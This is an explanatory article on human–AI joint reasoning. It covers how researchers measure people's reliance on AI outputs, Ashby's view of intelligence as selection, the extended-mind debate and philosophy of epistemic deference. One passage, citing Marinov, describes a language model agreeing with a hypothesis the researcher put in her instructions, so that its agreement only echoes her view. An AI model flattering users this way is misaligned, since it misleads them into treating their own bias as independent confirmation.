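# Human–AI joint reasoning: when people judge a system's outputs and when they accept them unjudged

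## What it is to judge an output, and what it is to accept one

In human–AI joint reasoning, a person uses an AI system to work out what is true or what to do. The person asks a question, the system returns an answer, a prediction or a draft, and the person makes the final decision about whether and how to use it. Together they make up a human–AI pair. Psychologists were already writing in the 1990s about people who followed automated aids too readily, and chatbots have widened the problem because they produce answers on almost any subject. Much of the research examines what the person does between receiving an output and using it.

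A council officer writing a report on housing needs the share of households in her city that rent from a private landlord. She asks a chatbot, which returns 23% and names a census table. She opens the table, sees that the row for her city gives 23% and that the figure leaves out social housing, and types the number into her report with a reference. If she had instead pasted in the number and reference without opening the table, her report would have been word for word the same.

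In the first telling, the figure is a judged product, meaning that someone has tested it against evidence, skill or an independent check, could have rejected it, and now answers for it. In the second, the officer accepts the figure without judgment, taking it over with no test that could have led to its rejection. Neither definition depends on whether the output is correct. If the census table contained a misprint, the officer who looked the figure up would have a judged product that was false, while the officer who pasted a true figure would still not have judged it. Both officers will have to defend the number if a councillor challenges it, so being answerable for an output is not enough to make it judged. Opening the table would not have counted as a test either if the first officer had meant to use 23% whatever she found there.

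### The judge and the advisor

Most experiments on the subject use a design from older research on advice between people. In this design, called a judge–advisor system, an advisor offers a recommendation or information, and a judge makes the decision alone. A patient deciding whether to follow a doctor's recommendation is a judge in this sense, and so is the council officer. The word names a role, which a person can hold without judging anything.

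In the usual experiment, the participant answers a question, sees the system's answer, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found this sequence in 20. The first answer lets the researcher see what the advice changed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of the change. Switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the system's. Weight of advice is used for quantities and measures how far people move toward the system's answer. Someone who guesses 100, is told 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the distance, which is a weight of 0.5.

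Both are measures of reliance, which means acting on an output. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the system's answer, given that the person's own answer was different. The condition is needed because when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whose answer the person went with. It also means the layout fits the officer's case poorly, since she had no figure of her own in mind when she asked and the chatbot had no answer to change.

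### Four cells

None of these numbers measures whether the person was right to follow the output, so researchers also sort each decision by whether the output was correct and whether the person accepted it. Suppose the officer asks a system 100 yes-or-no questions, it answers 80 correctly, and she checks the answers as well as she can.

| | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 64 (appropriate reliance) | 16 (underreliance) | 80 |
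| Output wrong | 4 (overreliance) | 16 (appropriate reliance) | 20 |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. The officer does this 80 times out of 100.

A colleague who accepts all of the same 100 answers without reading them takes 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so he also scores 80. The two people differ in discrimination, which is how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones, as distinct from how readily they accept any output. She accepted 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, while he accepted 100% of both. Someone who accepts everything can never do better than the system, so the pair cannot achieve what researchers call complementarity, where a pair performs better than either the person or the system would alone.

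Guo and colleagues separate the points a person loses by accepting too many or too few outputs from those she loses by accepting the wrong ones. If the officer and the system at first disagreed on all 100 questions, and a perfect judge could have told which outputs were right, that judge would have accepted 80 and scored 100. The officer accepted only 68. The best possible score with 68 acceptances is 88, so 12 of her 20 lost points come from accepting too seldom and the other 8 from accepting the wrong outputs. Her colleague also loses 20 points, all by accepting too often. Overall, the officer relies on the system too little, even though four of her decisions are in the overreliance cell. Guo and colleagues point to a similar mismatch in published studies, where pairs do worse than the system alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little, yet most of the lost accuracy comes from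 wrong advice that they accepted.

A higher score for appropriate reliance doesn't always mean better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, and gave them AI advice that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the system's verdict. Another also saw what the system had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with explanations. The second group had higher appropriate reliance (66.9% against 61.8%) because it accepted more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%), even though it rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). The extra information had made people readier to agree, which raised their score because the system was usually right. A participant who agreed every time without looking at the cars would have scored 75%,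 above the average of every group in the experiment.

### Outcomes and processes

The table records outcomes, but the two officers differ in how they came to accept the figure. The pasted 23% counts as appropriate reliance because it is true. If the census office had misprinted the row, the officer who checked it would be classed as overrelying, along with people who had not checked at all.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to this kind of scoring, which they call outcome-graded. They argue that seeing the best doctor in the world isn't inappropriate just because the treatment fails. They also imagine two identical loan applications on which a system gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the same decision on the same evidence is scored as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They prefer to grade the strategy,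 so that accepting a system's output is appropriate when people can expect the system to do better than they would. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time relies appropriately on a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even when it fails.

That seems fairer to the careful officer, but it still doesn't test whether a person judges the outputs. Someone who knows a system's record and never reads its answers passes the strategy test. Such a person may be reasonable, but they have not judged any of the answers.

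A newer scoring method that Raees and Papangelis describe gets a little closer. It excludes cases in which the person's first answer and the system's were both right or both wrong, since agreement there may be coincidence. It counts only whether people switched from a wrong answer to right advice, or kept a right answer against wrong advice. Ten of their 22 studies used it. But a participant who switches to the right answer on faith gets the same score as one who switches after finding a mistake in her own work.

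Rejection is an even cruder category, because it doesn't record what the person does next. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into a thousand classes with the help of a system that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when it is right, so both have near-perfect appropriate reliance. When they reject its answer, they have to classify the image themselves, and Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the system's help, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%. There is also no cell for a person who declines to answer. AI advice seems to discourage declining, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which used questions chosen so that the advice was almost always wrong.

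### Trust, and reliance without it

Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Either can occur without the other. An officer with ten minutes left may paste a figure from a system she distrusts, and a colleague who trusts the system may still look up every number because his office requires it. Answers to a questionnaire about trust are therefore weak evidence of what people accept. Raees and Papangelis add that people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

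Deference is believing or doing something on a source's word, without weighing the reasons oneself. It can be justified, as it often is when a patient defers to a good doctor. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of other available information. It can lead people to overlook what the aid fails to detect or to follow its advice when that advice is wrong.

### The calculator and the delegated argument

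In 2016 the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert described using tools to reduce mental work as cognitive offloading, a definition broad enough to include a calendar that reminds you of an appointment. AI researchers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean handing a defined subtask to a tool while keeping control of the reasoning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) contrast this with what they call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

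A calculator is the standard example of offloading. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) describe a student who multiplies two numbers on a calculator but still has to work out which numbers to multiply, why, and whether the result makes sense. Another student copies the whole word problem into a chatbot and pastes back the solution, handing over the problem as well as the arithmetic. The council officer does the same if she asks for the case for a rent cap and puts it into her report as her own view. We can learn little about what people hand over from how often they use the system. As *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) points out, two people can each call on an AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce a core argument.

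Offloading part of a task is different from judging the result. Hardly anyone checks a calculator. A person who reads off 1,776 for 37 times 48 has usually accepted that number without judging it, but has kept control of the reasoning around it. People can also judge what they delegate. If an officer asks an AI for the case for a rent cap, looks for evidence against each premise and drops the two that fail, the officer has judged the argument even though a machine produced it. The distinction between offloading and surrender concerns who controls the reasoning, and a person in full control may still leave some of the parts untested.

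Sources differ on whether and how to distinguish surrender from offloading. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) treats adopting answers without engagement as a harmful form of offloading, which it calls "answer offloading", and does not use a separate category. Nave, speaking to Wharton Executive Education for *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), added that in surrender the person does not recognise that the decision has passed to the machine. By that account, an officer who knowingly pastes in an answer as a deadline approaches has not surrendered, though the definition in the paper would still cover her.

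Surrender is harder to measure than to define because it happens in someone's head. Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and a chatbot that sometimes supplied that answer. People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong mostly followed its error, which the researchers counted as surrender. If people overrode the error and answered correctly, the researchers counted that as offloading. But some participants may have fallen for the tempting answer on their own and then found that the chatbot agreed. Like the four-cell table, this measure infers a process from an outcome.

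### A skimmed answer

Suppose the officer asks the system why private renting has grown in her city. She skims the four-paragraph answer, notices nothing odd, and uses it. Her skim was a test of a sort, since she would have stopped at a claim that 230% of households rent. Shaw and Nave would probably still count this as surrender, because their description of it allows a brief intuitive reaction before and after the system's answer, as long as no deliberation takes place.

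Speed does not determine whether a person has judged an output or merely accepted it. Fok and Weld treat checking as a matter of degree, and some outputs take only seconds to check. A person can follow a route drawn through a maze, for example, and know that it works. Their contrasting example is a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The system labels the review positive and highlights the praise, so anyone who reads only the highlights will find the wrong label plausible. Prior knowledge also matters. A glance is a real test for a housing economist, who might see that a figure is ten points too high where the officer would see nothing.

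Someone who skims an output seems to judge it only for the errors she would catch by reading that way, and to accept it without judgment as to any others. When the answer is fluent and the subject is unfamiliar to her, those others include most of the errors that matter. One could test this by inserting a wrong but believable figure and seeing whether she notices.

Laboratory experimenters do roughly that, so they can fill in all four cells, but only for tasks and errors they chose themselves. Trials with professionals measure how well the person and the system perform together on something closer to real work. Records of real conversations show scrutiny, where a user visibly checks or challenges an answer, but not what the user looked up in another window. Surveys and interviews show only what people believe or admit about their own checking. Studies over time track people's ability to judge.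 Single cases can trace one output from the screen to its consequences but can't show how common such cases are.

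## Theories of where the intelligence of a human–AI pair lies

When a person and an AI system answer a hard question together, the intelligence behind the answer could lie in the person, in the system, or in how the two work together. Each theory gives the person's checking a different role. If the intelligence lies in how the person chooses among outputs, the pair loses it when nobody judges them. If it lies in the system, the person's checks may add little. If it belongs to the pair as a whole, the check could be anywhere in the arrangement, including in a rule that a colleague wrote years earlier.

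### Choosing as the hard part

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby made the classic argument for locating the intelligence in the person. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that producing ideas is easy and choosing among them is hard. A child doodling symbols might by luck write down the identity cos²x + sin²x = 1. By Ashby's calculation, if the left and right turns of colliding air molecules were read as a code, every cubic centimetre of air would produce that equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The child is not a mathematician, because he would just as readily write that the sum equals 2. Once he has learned some mathematics, he writes fewer equations because he no longer writes the false ones. Ashby thought people should admire geniuses for how well they sort ideas rather than for producing them, since even a kaleidoscope or a sheep's entrails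 can supply new ideas in any quantity.

Ashby's textbook from the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, extends the claim to problems in general. For example, someone solving a puzzle about how many apples John has in his sack has to pick one number out of all the possible numbers. On this view, a chatbot supplies its user with many candidate answers, but the user still has the difficult job of choosing among them.

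Selection can be measured in bits, the unit of information theory. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so if a share p of a system's outputs is good, finding a good one takes −log₂ p bits. A better generator therefore leaves less for the selector to do. Selection takes 3 bits when one draft in eight is good, because eight drafts must be halved three times to leave one, and about 0.07 bits when 95 in 100 are good.

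The definition in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, requires choices that are better than chance, so narrowing the options isn't enough. If the council officer picks one of eight drafts with her eyes shut, she has also gone from eight to one, but seven times out of eight she has picked a bad draft. One way to account for this is to score selection as log₂(q/p) bits, where q is the share of good outputs among those a person accepts and p is the share in the whole supply. Picking blindly leaves q equal to p on average and scores zero, while a perfect selector scores −log₂ p.

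The officer received 100 answers, of which 80 were right, and accepted 68, of which 64 were right. Her selection raised the share of right answers from 80% to 94%, a gain of 0.23 bits per accepted answer out of a possible 0.32. Her colleague, who accepted all 100 unread, contributed nothing by this measure. The measure doesn't count the 16 right answers the officer rejected, so it shows how much she improved the accuracy of the accepted answers, not how well she did overall.

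The tiny figure for a good system can also mislead, because most outputs contain more than one claim. Suppose a housing report makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The whole report is right only about 36% of the time, and finding a fully correct one takes about 1.5 bits. An officer who can test the claims separately has a much easier job than one who has to request a new report whenever something is wrong. Ashby illustrated how large this difference can be with a problem that has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. At one trial a second, nobody could ever finish testing every combination, but if the components can be settled one at a time, the job takes a little over a day.

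Ashby wanted to show that people could build machines cleverer than themselves, not to defend the person's role. To do so, he had to answer the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He answered by splitting the selection into two stages. For example, a man decides which of two plumbers to ring, a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a 15.6-bit choice. A designer can likewise make a small choice that sets off a much larger one.

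The argument that intelligence is selection can favour the machine as well as the person. Unlike the sheep's entrails that a diviner reads, a language model has ruled out nearly every possible string of words before anyone reads its answer. Picking out one reply of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,560 bits. Many other replies would have served, so the useful selection is smaller, but it is still far larger than the 3 bits a person adds by choosing well among eight drafts. If intelligence is selection and bits measure it, most of the pair's intelligence is in the machine.

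The plumber example suggests a problem with measuring contributions by the size of each selection. The secretary made by far the larger selection, but her employer chose the plumber, and any knowledge of who does good work went into that one-bit choice. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* accepts both ways of judging a contribution. A crane's designer knows that the operator supplies almost none of the power, while the man who runs the quay cares only that the operator can now load ships. Ashby also compared the basic amplifier to a boy who seems strong only because his father does the lifting.

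### The horse and the mirror

At the start of the twentieth century, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. Thousands of people watched him, including expert animal trainers, and for months none of them could find a signal. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that the horse was responding to tiny movements his questioners made unintentionally, and described the case in *Clever Hans*. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, Hans was right 89% of the time when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, knew the answer and stood in view, but only 6% of the time when von Osten did not know the answer.

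Ashby described one agent picking an object from a series while another calls out "reject" or "accept" as each comes up. The case of the horse Clever Hans fits this scheme closely. Hans tapped through the numbers in order, and his owner, von Osten, accepted one of them with a small change of posture. Von Osten did all the arithmetic, but he didn't know that he was choosing, and he took the answers as proof that his horse could count. Intelligence can therefore come entirely from the person even when the person doesn't judge the output. A user who words a question so that only one reply is welcome, and then treats that reply as confirmation, is in much the same position.

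A language model may mirror the intelligence of the person using it. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski proposed this in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022). He was struck by how differently clever people had judged similar systems. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, fed absurd questions to OpenAI's GPT-3 and found it clueless. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, talked to Google's LaMDA about its inner life and concluded that it was sentient. Sejnowski suggested that the models had mirrored both men, and that such interviews may reveal more about the interviewer than about the machine. He also showed how much a model's answers depend on priming, which means putting instructions or examples before a question. He later said in UC San Diego's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Mirrors Its Users to Appear Intelligent* that when he talks to ChatGPT, "it seems as though another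 neuroscientist is talking back to me."

Pfungst's method can test the stronger version of the idea directly, by asking a question to which nobody present knows the answer. Hans failed that test, but language models pass it every day, whenever someone asks for a fact she doesn't know, looks it up and finds that the system was right. Whatever these systems reflect, the knowledge in their answers often isn't the user's.

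Sejnowski's claim is weaker and passes this test, because it concerns only the level at which a system seems to perform. He proposed checking it by having people rate both the interviewer and the model to see whether the ratings correlate. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. A good journalist gets better answers than a bad one from the same expert, but the expertise is still the expert's. The correlation would show that the question matters, which is a real contribution by the person but a smaller one than calling the model a mirror implies.

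A model's tendency to mirror its user matters most when the user already has an opinion. Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, describes how a model may agree with a hypothesis that a researcher includes in her instructions, and how she may then count that agreement as further evidence. He advises researchers to get a model's first assessment before telling it what they think. Such agreement reverses selection in Ashby's sense, because the system has picked, from everything it could have written, the answer she was already inclined to accept. Her acceptance is therefore almost no evidence of the answer's quality.

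### A third system

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave object that this division assumes all thinking happens inside the brain. Their Tri-System Theory adds artificial cognition as System 3, which is external to the nervous system, runs automatically, draws on large amounts of data, and responds to the person and the situation as they change.

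They then map the routes from a question to an answer. In ordinary deliberation, something about a first intuition seems wrong, which triggers System 2. In what they call autopilot, a person passes the question to the AI and adopts its answer without thinking. Other routes loop back, as when someone verifies an answer before adopting it, or when long exposure to AI answers changes what feels intuitively right. They locate the intelligence case by case, rather than always in the machine, by asking whether a person formed each judgment in her own mind, formed it with an AI's help, or had the AI form it for her.

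"System 3" may be only a new name for a tool or an adviser. A calculator is also external and automatic, and a colleague is external and responds to questions. In a May 2026 commentary written with help from the chatbot Claude, Jim Shimabukuro argues that Shaw and Nave never show that their theory predicts anything that automation bias doesn't. He adds that they did not isolate autopilot, because they used puzzles designed to trigger an intuition first.

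Shaw and Nave answer the charge that they have only renamed a tool. Unlike a calculator, an AI system can propose options a person had not considered, point out a contradiction, and supply the reasons she later uses to defend her decision. It can do all of this while she is still thinking, and she can decide from moment to moment how much to hand over. Shaw and Nave argue that older ideas such as automation bias and the extended mind do not model this ongoing choice.

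But a human advisor can also do all of those things. Judge–advisor research has studied people who receive recommendations with reasons, without needing to treat the advisor as part of the judge's cognitive system. An experimenter could test the two descriptions by giving all participants the same wrong answers in the same words and telling half the participants that a person wrote them. Shaw and Nave compared people who had a chatbot with people who had none, so their results fit either description. Their findings are just as interesting if the chatbot was an advisor, and the new name alone doesn't explain them.

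A different objection is that a language model is the wrong sort of thing to hold intelligence. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that such a model is not an autonomous agent. Unlike an organism, it does not produce and maintain itself through its own activity or set its own goals, and it usually responds only when somebody writes to it, rather than starting and sustaining its own interactions with the world. They call it a "library-that-talks".

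This may all be true without settling where the problem-solving happens. Ashby said he had no interest in the "real" nature of intelligence, because people have problems and want answers. In his textbook, he imagines a talking Black Box that keeps giving correct answers to difficult problems, and concludes that we could hardly deny that its behavior was the equivalent of high intelligence, a standard that a talking library would also meet if it were usually right.

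Later results make it hard to treat the machine as only a source of candidates for people to judge. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which systems overtook human experts. On a set of graduate-level science questions published in late 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model 39%, but the best models passed the specialists within about a year. In 2025 a Google DeepMind system earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working from the problems as written and within the contestants' time limit. By late 2026 systems were producing major mathematical results with little human input and without people separating their good steps from their bad ones.

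In such cases the person still chooses the problem. In Ashby's example, people would tell a machine for reorganising society that unemployment must stay under 100,000, violent crimes under ten a week, and family income above £500 a year. The machine would then search for an organisation that met those conditions. Stating the conditions takes very little selection compared with the search, but without them no result would count as a solution. Barandiaran and Almendros identify the same gap when they say that a language model does not generate its own goals. Someone who wants to locate the intelligence in the person can still argue that the person chooses the problem, but this is a much narrower claim than the one about sorting ideas, and it doesn't show that the person can judge the solution.

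### A trained person with tools

In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart took up Ashby's idea of amplifying intelligence. Ashby had written about machines, but Engelbart considered a person together with her language, tools, methods, and training in using them. He held that the intelligence of this whole unit is spread through a hierarchy of processes, many of which are not intelligent on their own. To show how much depends on even a simple tool, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He argued that if writing had always been that laborious, people would have recorded less and organized their thinking differently.

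Engelbart's view explains a difference that the other accounts explain poorly. The officer who opens the census table and the officer who pastes in 23% without checking it may be equally bright, and they use the same chatbot, but their methods differ. The first has a habit of tracing figures to their source, which somebody probably taught her, and the census office built the table so that people could look things up. On Engelbart's account, that habit and that table are as much a part of the unit's intelligence as the chatbot is. An employer who wants better reports might improve either before paying for a better model.

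The best-known case study for this view comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who watched navigation teams on US Navy ships. Near land, sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks and report their bearings. Another sailor writes the bearings down, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. No member of the team works out the ship's position alone. Three lines seldom cross at exactly one point, but a large triangle between them is a sign that somebody has made a mistake. Because this check is built into the procedure, a sailor could follow it without any theory of error and still get a position that the team had tested.

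Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *From Consumption to Reflection*, apply Hutchins's idea of distributed cognition to people working with language models. They argue that reasoning arises from the coordination and correction between the two, and that a model can take part in it without having a body, goals or intentions. But people like coherent explanations and language models produce them, so each can reinforce the other's mistakes, which they call relational drift. In Hutchins's navigation team, the bearings come from separate sightings, so a mistake in one shows up against the others, whereas when a person and a chatbot share a bias, comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistake.

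Critics of such views say that being connected to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinking. A mathematician's pencil contributes to a proof but doesn't do mathematics. Defenders reply that it depends on the role a thing plays. A pencil doesn't help decide the next step, whereas a plotted line or a chatbot's suggestion can change the step people take. This reply seems fair as a point about explanation, since looking inside one person's head may not be enough to explain why a ship went aground or why a report contains a false figure.

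Treating the pair as a single system works less well for assigning responsibility. When a councillor challenges a figure in a report, she will want a person to answer for it, and "the system as a whole reached it" would not satisfy her. Marinov describes a proposal by the philosophers Ferrario, Facchini and Termine that a successful human–AI pair can form a "hybrid epistemic subject", to which we may sometimes ascribe expertise that neither partner has alone. Marinov accepts that work with several models involves shared cognition, but holds that the researcher remains responsible for the conclusion. The two positions are compatible, because a pair can have expertise that neither partner has alone while the person remains responsible for what it concludes.

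Barandiaran and Almendros describe a further complication, which they call midtended agency. Older tools help people carry out intentions they already have, but a language model can take part in forming the intention. For example, an officer starts typing a paragraph about rents, the system offers a sentence recommending a cap, and she accepts it as what she was about to write. If this happens often, even the choice of goals, the only part left to the person under the selection argument, may not be hers alone.

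### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers put forward the boldest philosophical form of the coupled view, arguing that parts of a person's mind can lie outside her head. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides their argument into two halves. In the first, which concerns processing, they suggest that a calculator someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of her thinking. The second concerns beliefs and is more disputed.

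In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook that he takes everywhere. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. We would say that Inga believed the museum was at that address even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because he relies on the notebook as she relies on her memory.

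Clark and Chalmers did not want every phone book to count as part of everyone's mind, so they listed features that set Otto's notebook apart. Otto always has it with him, can easily get information from it, and automatically endorses what he reads in it. He doesn't investigate his notes before acting on them, just as Inga doesn't investigate her memory of the address before setting off.

This last condition has a puzzling result when applied to AI. The careless officer who pastes in the chatbot's 23% unread has extended her mind, while the careful officer who looks the figure up in the census table has only used a reference work, because she has not endorsed the chatbot's answer automatically. Margondai and colleagues accept this result. They describe a well-used model as "consulted, not extended," because language models are often wrong while sounding sure, and people therefore should not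 endorse their outputs automatically.

The puzzle looks less severe given how the addresses got into Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers mention that Otto consciously endorsed each entry at some point in the past, and that it is there because he did. They were unsure whether a belief requires this, since people may acquire beliefs without consciously endorsing them. Past endorsement matters a great deal for a chatbot's outputs. Otto can trust the page today because he judged the fact when he wrote it down. The officer who pastes in 23% trusts the figure automatically too, but she never judged it. Her careful colleague, who checks the figure and saves it in her own notes, can consult those notes next month without checking again, as Otto does. On this reading, an output can become part of an extended memory because someone judged it first.

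Gertler's division of the argument also helps, because automatic endorsement is a condition for stored beliefs, whereas much of what people do with AI is closer to processing. "The Extended Mind" discusses Tetris players, who rotate a falling block on the screen to see whether it fits because that is quicker than imagining the rotation. They try each position without endorsing it as the right one. Similarly, people ordinarily think by having hunches and rejecting some of them. If rejected hunches are part of a person's reasoning, a chatbot's rejected suggestions could be too, and checking its outputs would not stop it from being part of her mind. This will not persuade someone who already finds the extended mind implausible, but on this account a person can extend her mind with a system and still judge what it produces.

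Margondai and colleagues report that Clark, Paul Smart and Robert Clowes argued in 2025 that the theory fits the way some language models are now built and used. These models use retrieval, meaning they look up passages in a store of documents and base their answers on them. The store resembles Otto's notebook, but how far this answers the worry about endorsement depends on who filled it. If an officer has put in only tables and reports that she has examined, she has some grounds for trusting what comes back, although the model may still misread a passage. If the store is the open web, nobody has endorsed each entry as Otto did by writing it down.

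In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed the term "AI extenders" for systems that extend what a person can think or do. As Margondai and colleagues explain, they did not require automatic endorsement, so a system can still be an extender if a person checks everything it produces. They emphasized how these systems differ from notebooks. An AI system is capable in its own right and adapts to its user, so she may lose some of her own ability, come to depend on the system, or be manipulated through it by whoever controls it. Otto runs few of these risks because his notebook contains only what he wrote.

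Under this solution, the term "extender" no longer distinguishes judging a system's outputs from accepting them unjudged, so it applies to both officers. The term is useful for studying what a system does to the people who use it, but poorly suited to finding out whether anyone tested a particular answer.

### Splitting the credit

Hernández-Orallo and Vold define an extender partly by the effect of removing it. The person loses the benefit and sometimes ends up worse off than before she had the extender. Removing each partner in turn can also help measure where the intelligence of the pair lies. For example, an officer working alone might get 40 out of 100 questions right, a system alone 60, and the two together 70.

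Adding the officer to the system raises the score from 60 to 70, so she seems to contribute 10, but if she is added first, she contributes 40. Her share depends on the order, and the way they work doesn't determine which order is correct. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each partner's contribution over every possible order of joining.

| Order | Officer adds | System adds | Total |
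|---|---|---|---|
| Officer first | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| System first | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 45 | 70 |

The averages always add up to the pair's score, so they are useful for dividing a bonus or a fee. For most practical decisions, one of the other rows is more informative. The 10 is relevant to a council that already has the system and is deciding whether to keep the officer on the task, and the 30 is relevant to an officer deciding whether to pay for the system.

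Even the averages depend on the score assumed when neither partner takes part, which the table sets at zero. If the questions were multiple choice with five options, guessing would get 20 right. Neither partner would be credited with those points, so the split would be 15 for the officer and 35 for the system. The "system alone" score also depends on some human work, since somebody had to write the questions. On the selection view, choosing a good question may be the most valuable thing a person does.

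The method also gives people credit for abilities they never used. Suppose a colleague would also score 40 alone but pastes in every answer from the system unread, so the pair scores 60. He adds 40 if he comes first and nothing if he comes second, so his Shapley value is 20, even though the system would have scored 60 without him. If he interfered and brought the pair down to 55, he would still receive 17.5. In real trials, pairs do sometimes score below their better member.

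A score of 70 also doesn't show how the officer earned her 25 points. She may have tested every answer and corrected ten mistakes. Or she may know from experience that the system is weak on local history, answer those questions herself, and paste in the system's answers to the rest without reading them. The second strategy could be sensible, and it gets the same score and the same share of the credit, but most of what she hands in would be output that nobody had judged.

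## When accepting an output unchecked is reasonable

No one can check everything they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) wrote that he believed smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding, though he had evidence for neither. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them. Checking an AI system's output only shifts this dependence to another source. When the council officer looks up the chatbot's 23% in the census table, she trusts the census office to have counted properly.

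If people can't avoid accepting some things unchecked, doing so must sometimes be reasonable. Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable, but simple arithmetic can help people work out when a check is worth the effort.

### Good reasons at second hand

Suppose A has evidence that a claim is true, and B has none but has good reasons to think that A has carried out the inquiry needed to find out. Hardwig concludes that B then has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B could not carry out the inquiry, judge its quality or follow A's explanation of it. Otherwise, he argues, most people's beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, because the society holds far more knowledge than one person could learn, and those beliefs would become more irrational as the society learned more.

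Hardwig also argues that a layperson can raise an objection to what an expert tells her, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself." Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of its authors would not have known how their colleagues had reached a given number in it.

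Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is protecting colleagues. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend belief or admit that her choice between them has no rational basis. A chain of people relying on one another must also end with somebody who has the evidence. A chatbot's answer may not meet this last condition. If the 23% came from the census table, the chain ends at the census office, but if the model merely produced a likely-looking number, the chain doesn't lead to anyone who has the evidence. The officer would see the same sentence on her screen in both cases.

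### Replacing one's own reasons

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that when a person defers to an authority, the fact that the authority believes something should replace her own reasons on the matter, not just be weighed heavily alongside them. This is justified when she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out herself. She still has her own reasons, but she doesn't weigh them against the authority's belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light, who may know that she is in a hurry but doesn't weigh that against the law.

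The main argument for accepting an answer unchecked comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do on some range of questions, and you have no other relevant information. If you make up your own mind first and then lean towards the authority's answer, you will be wrong as often as it is when you end up agreeing with it, but as often as you were before when you still go against it. You can therefore match the authority's overall accuracy only by following it every time. Zagzebski adds that if a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

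Lackey objects that if an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons, the person has no defence against a bad authority. She imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, her authority on morals, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. On this view, the churchgoer should believe him despite everything she knows about men and women. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can show that someone is not an authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. But a claim is outrageous only in light of other things a person knows, and Lackey points out that recognising it as outrageous already involves weighing the authority's word against that knowledge.

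Lackey also denies that Raz's argument supports replacement. Someone who kept all her own reasons but always let the authority outweigh them would be right just as often as someone who replaced them. Someone who followed the authority except when its claim was highly doubtful would do better than the rats. Lackey therefore thinks we should treat experts as advisors, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides.

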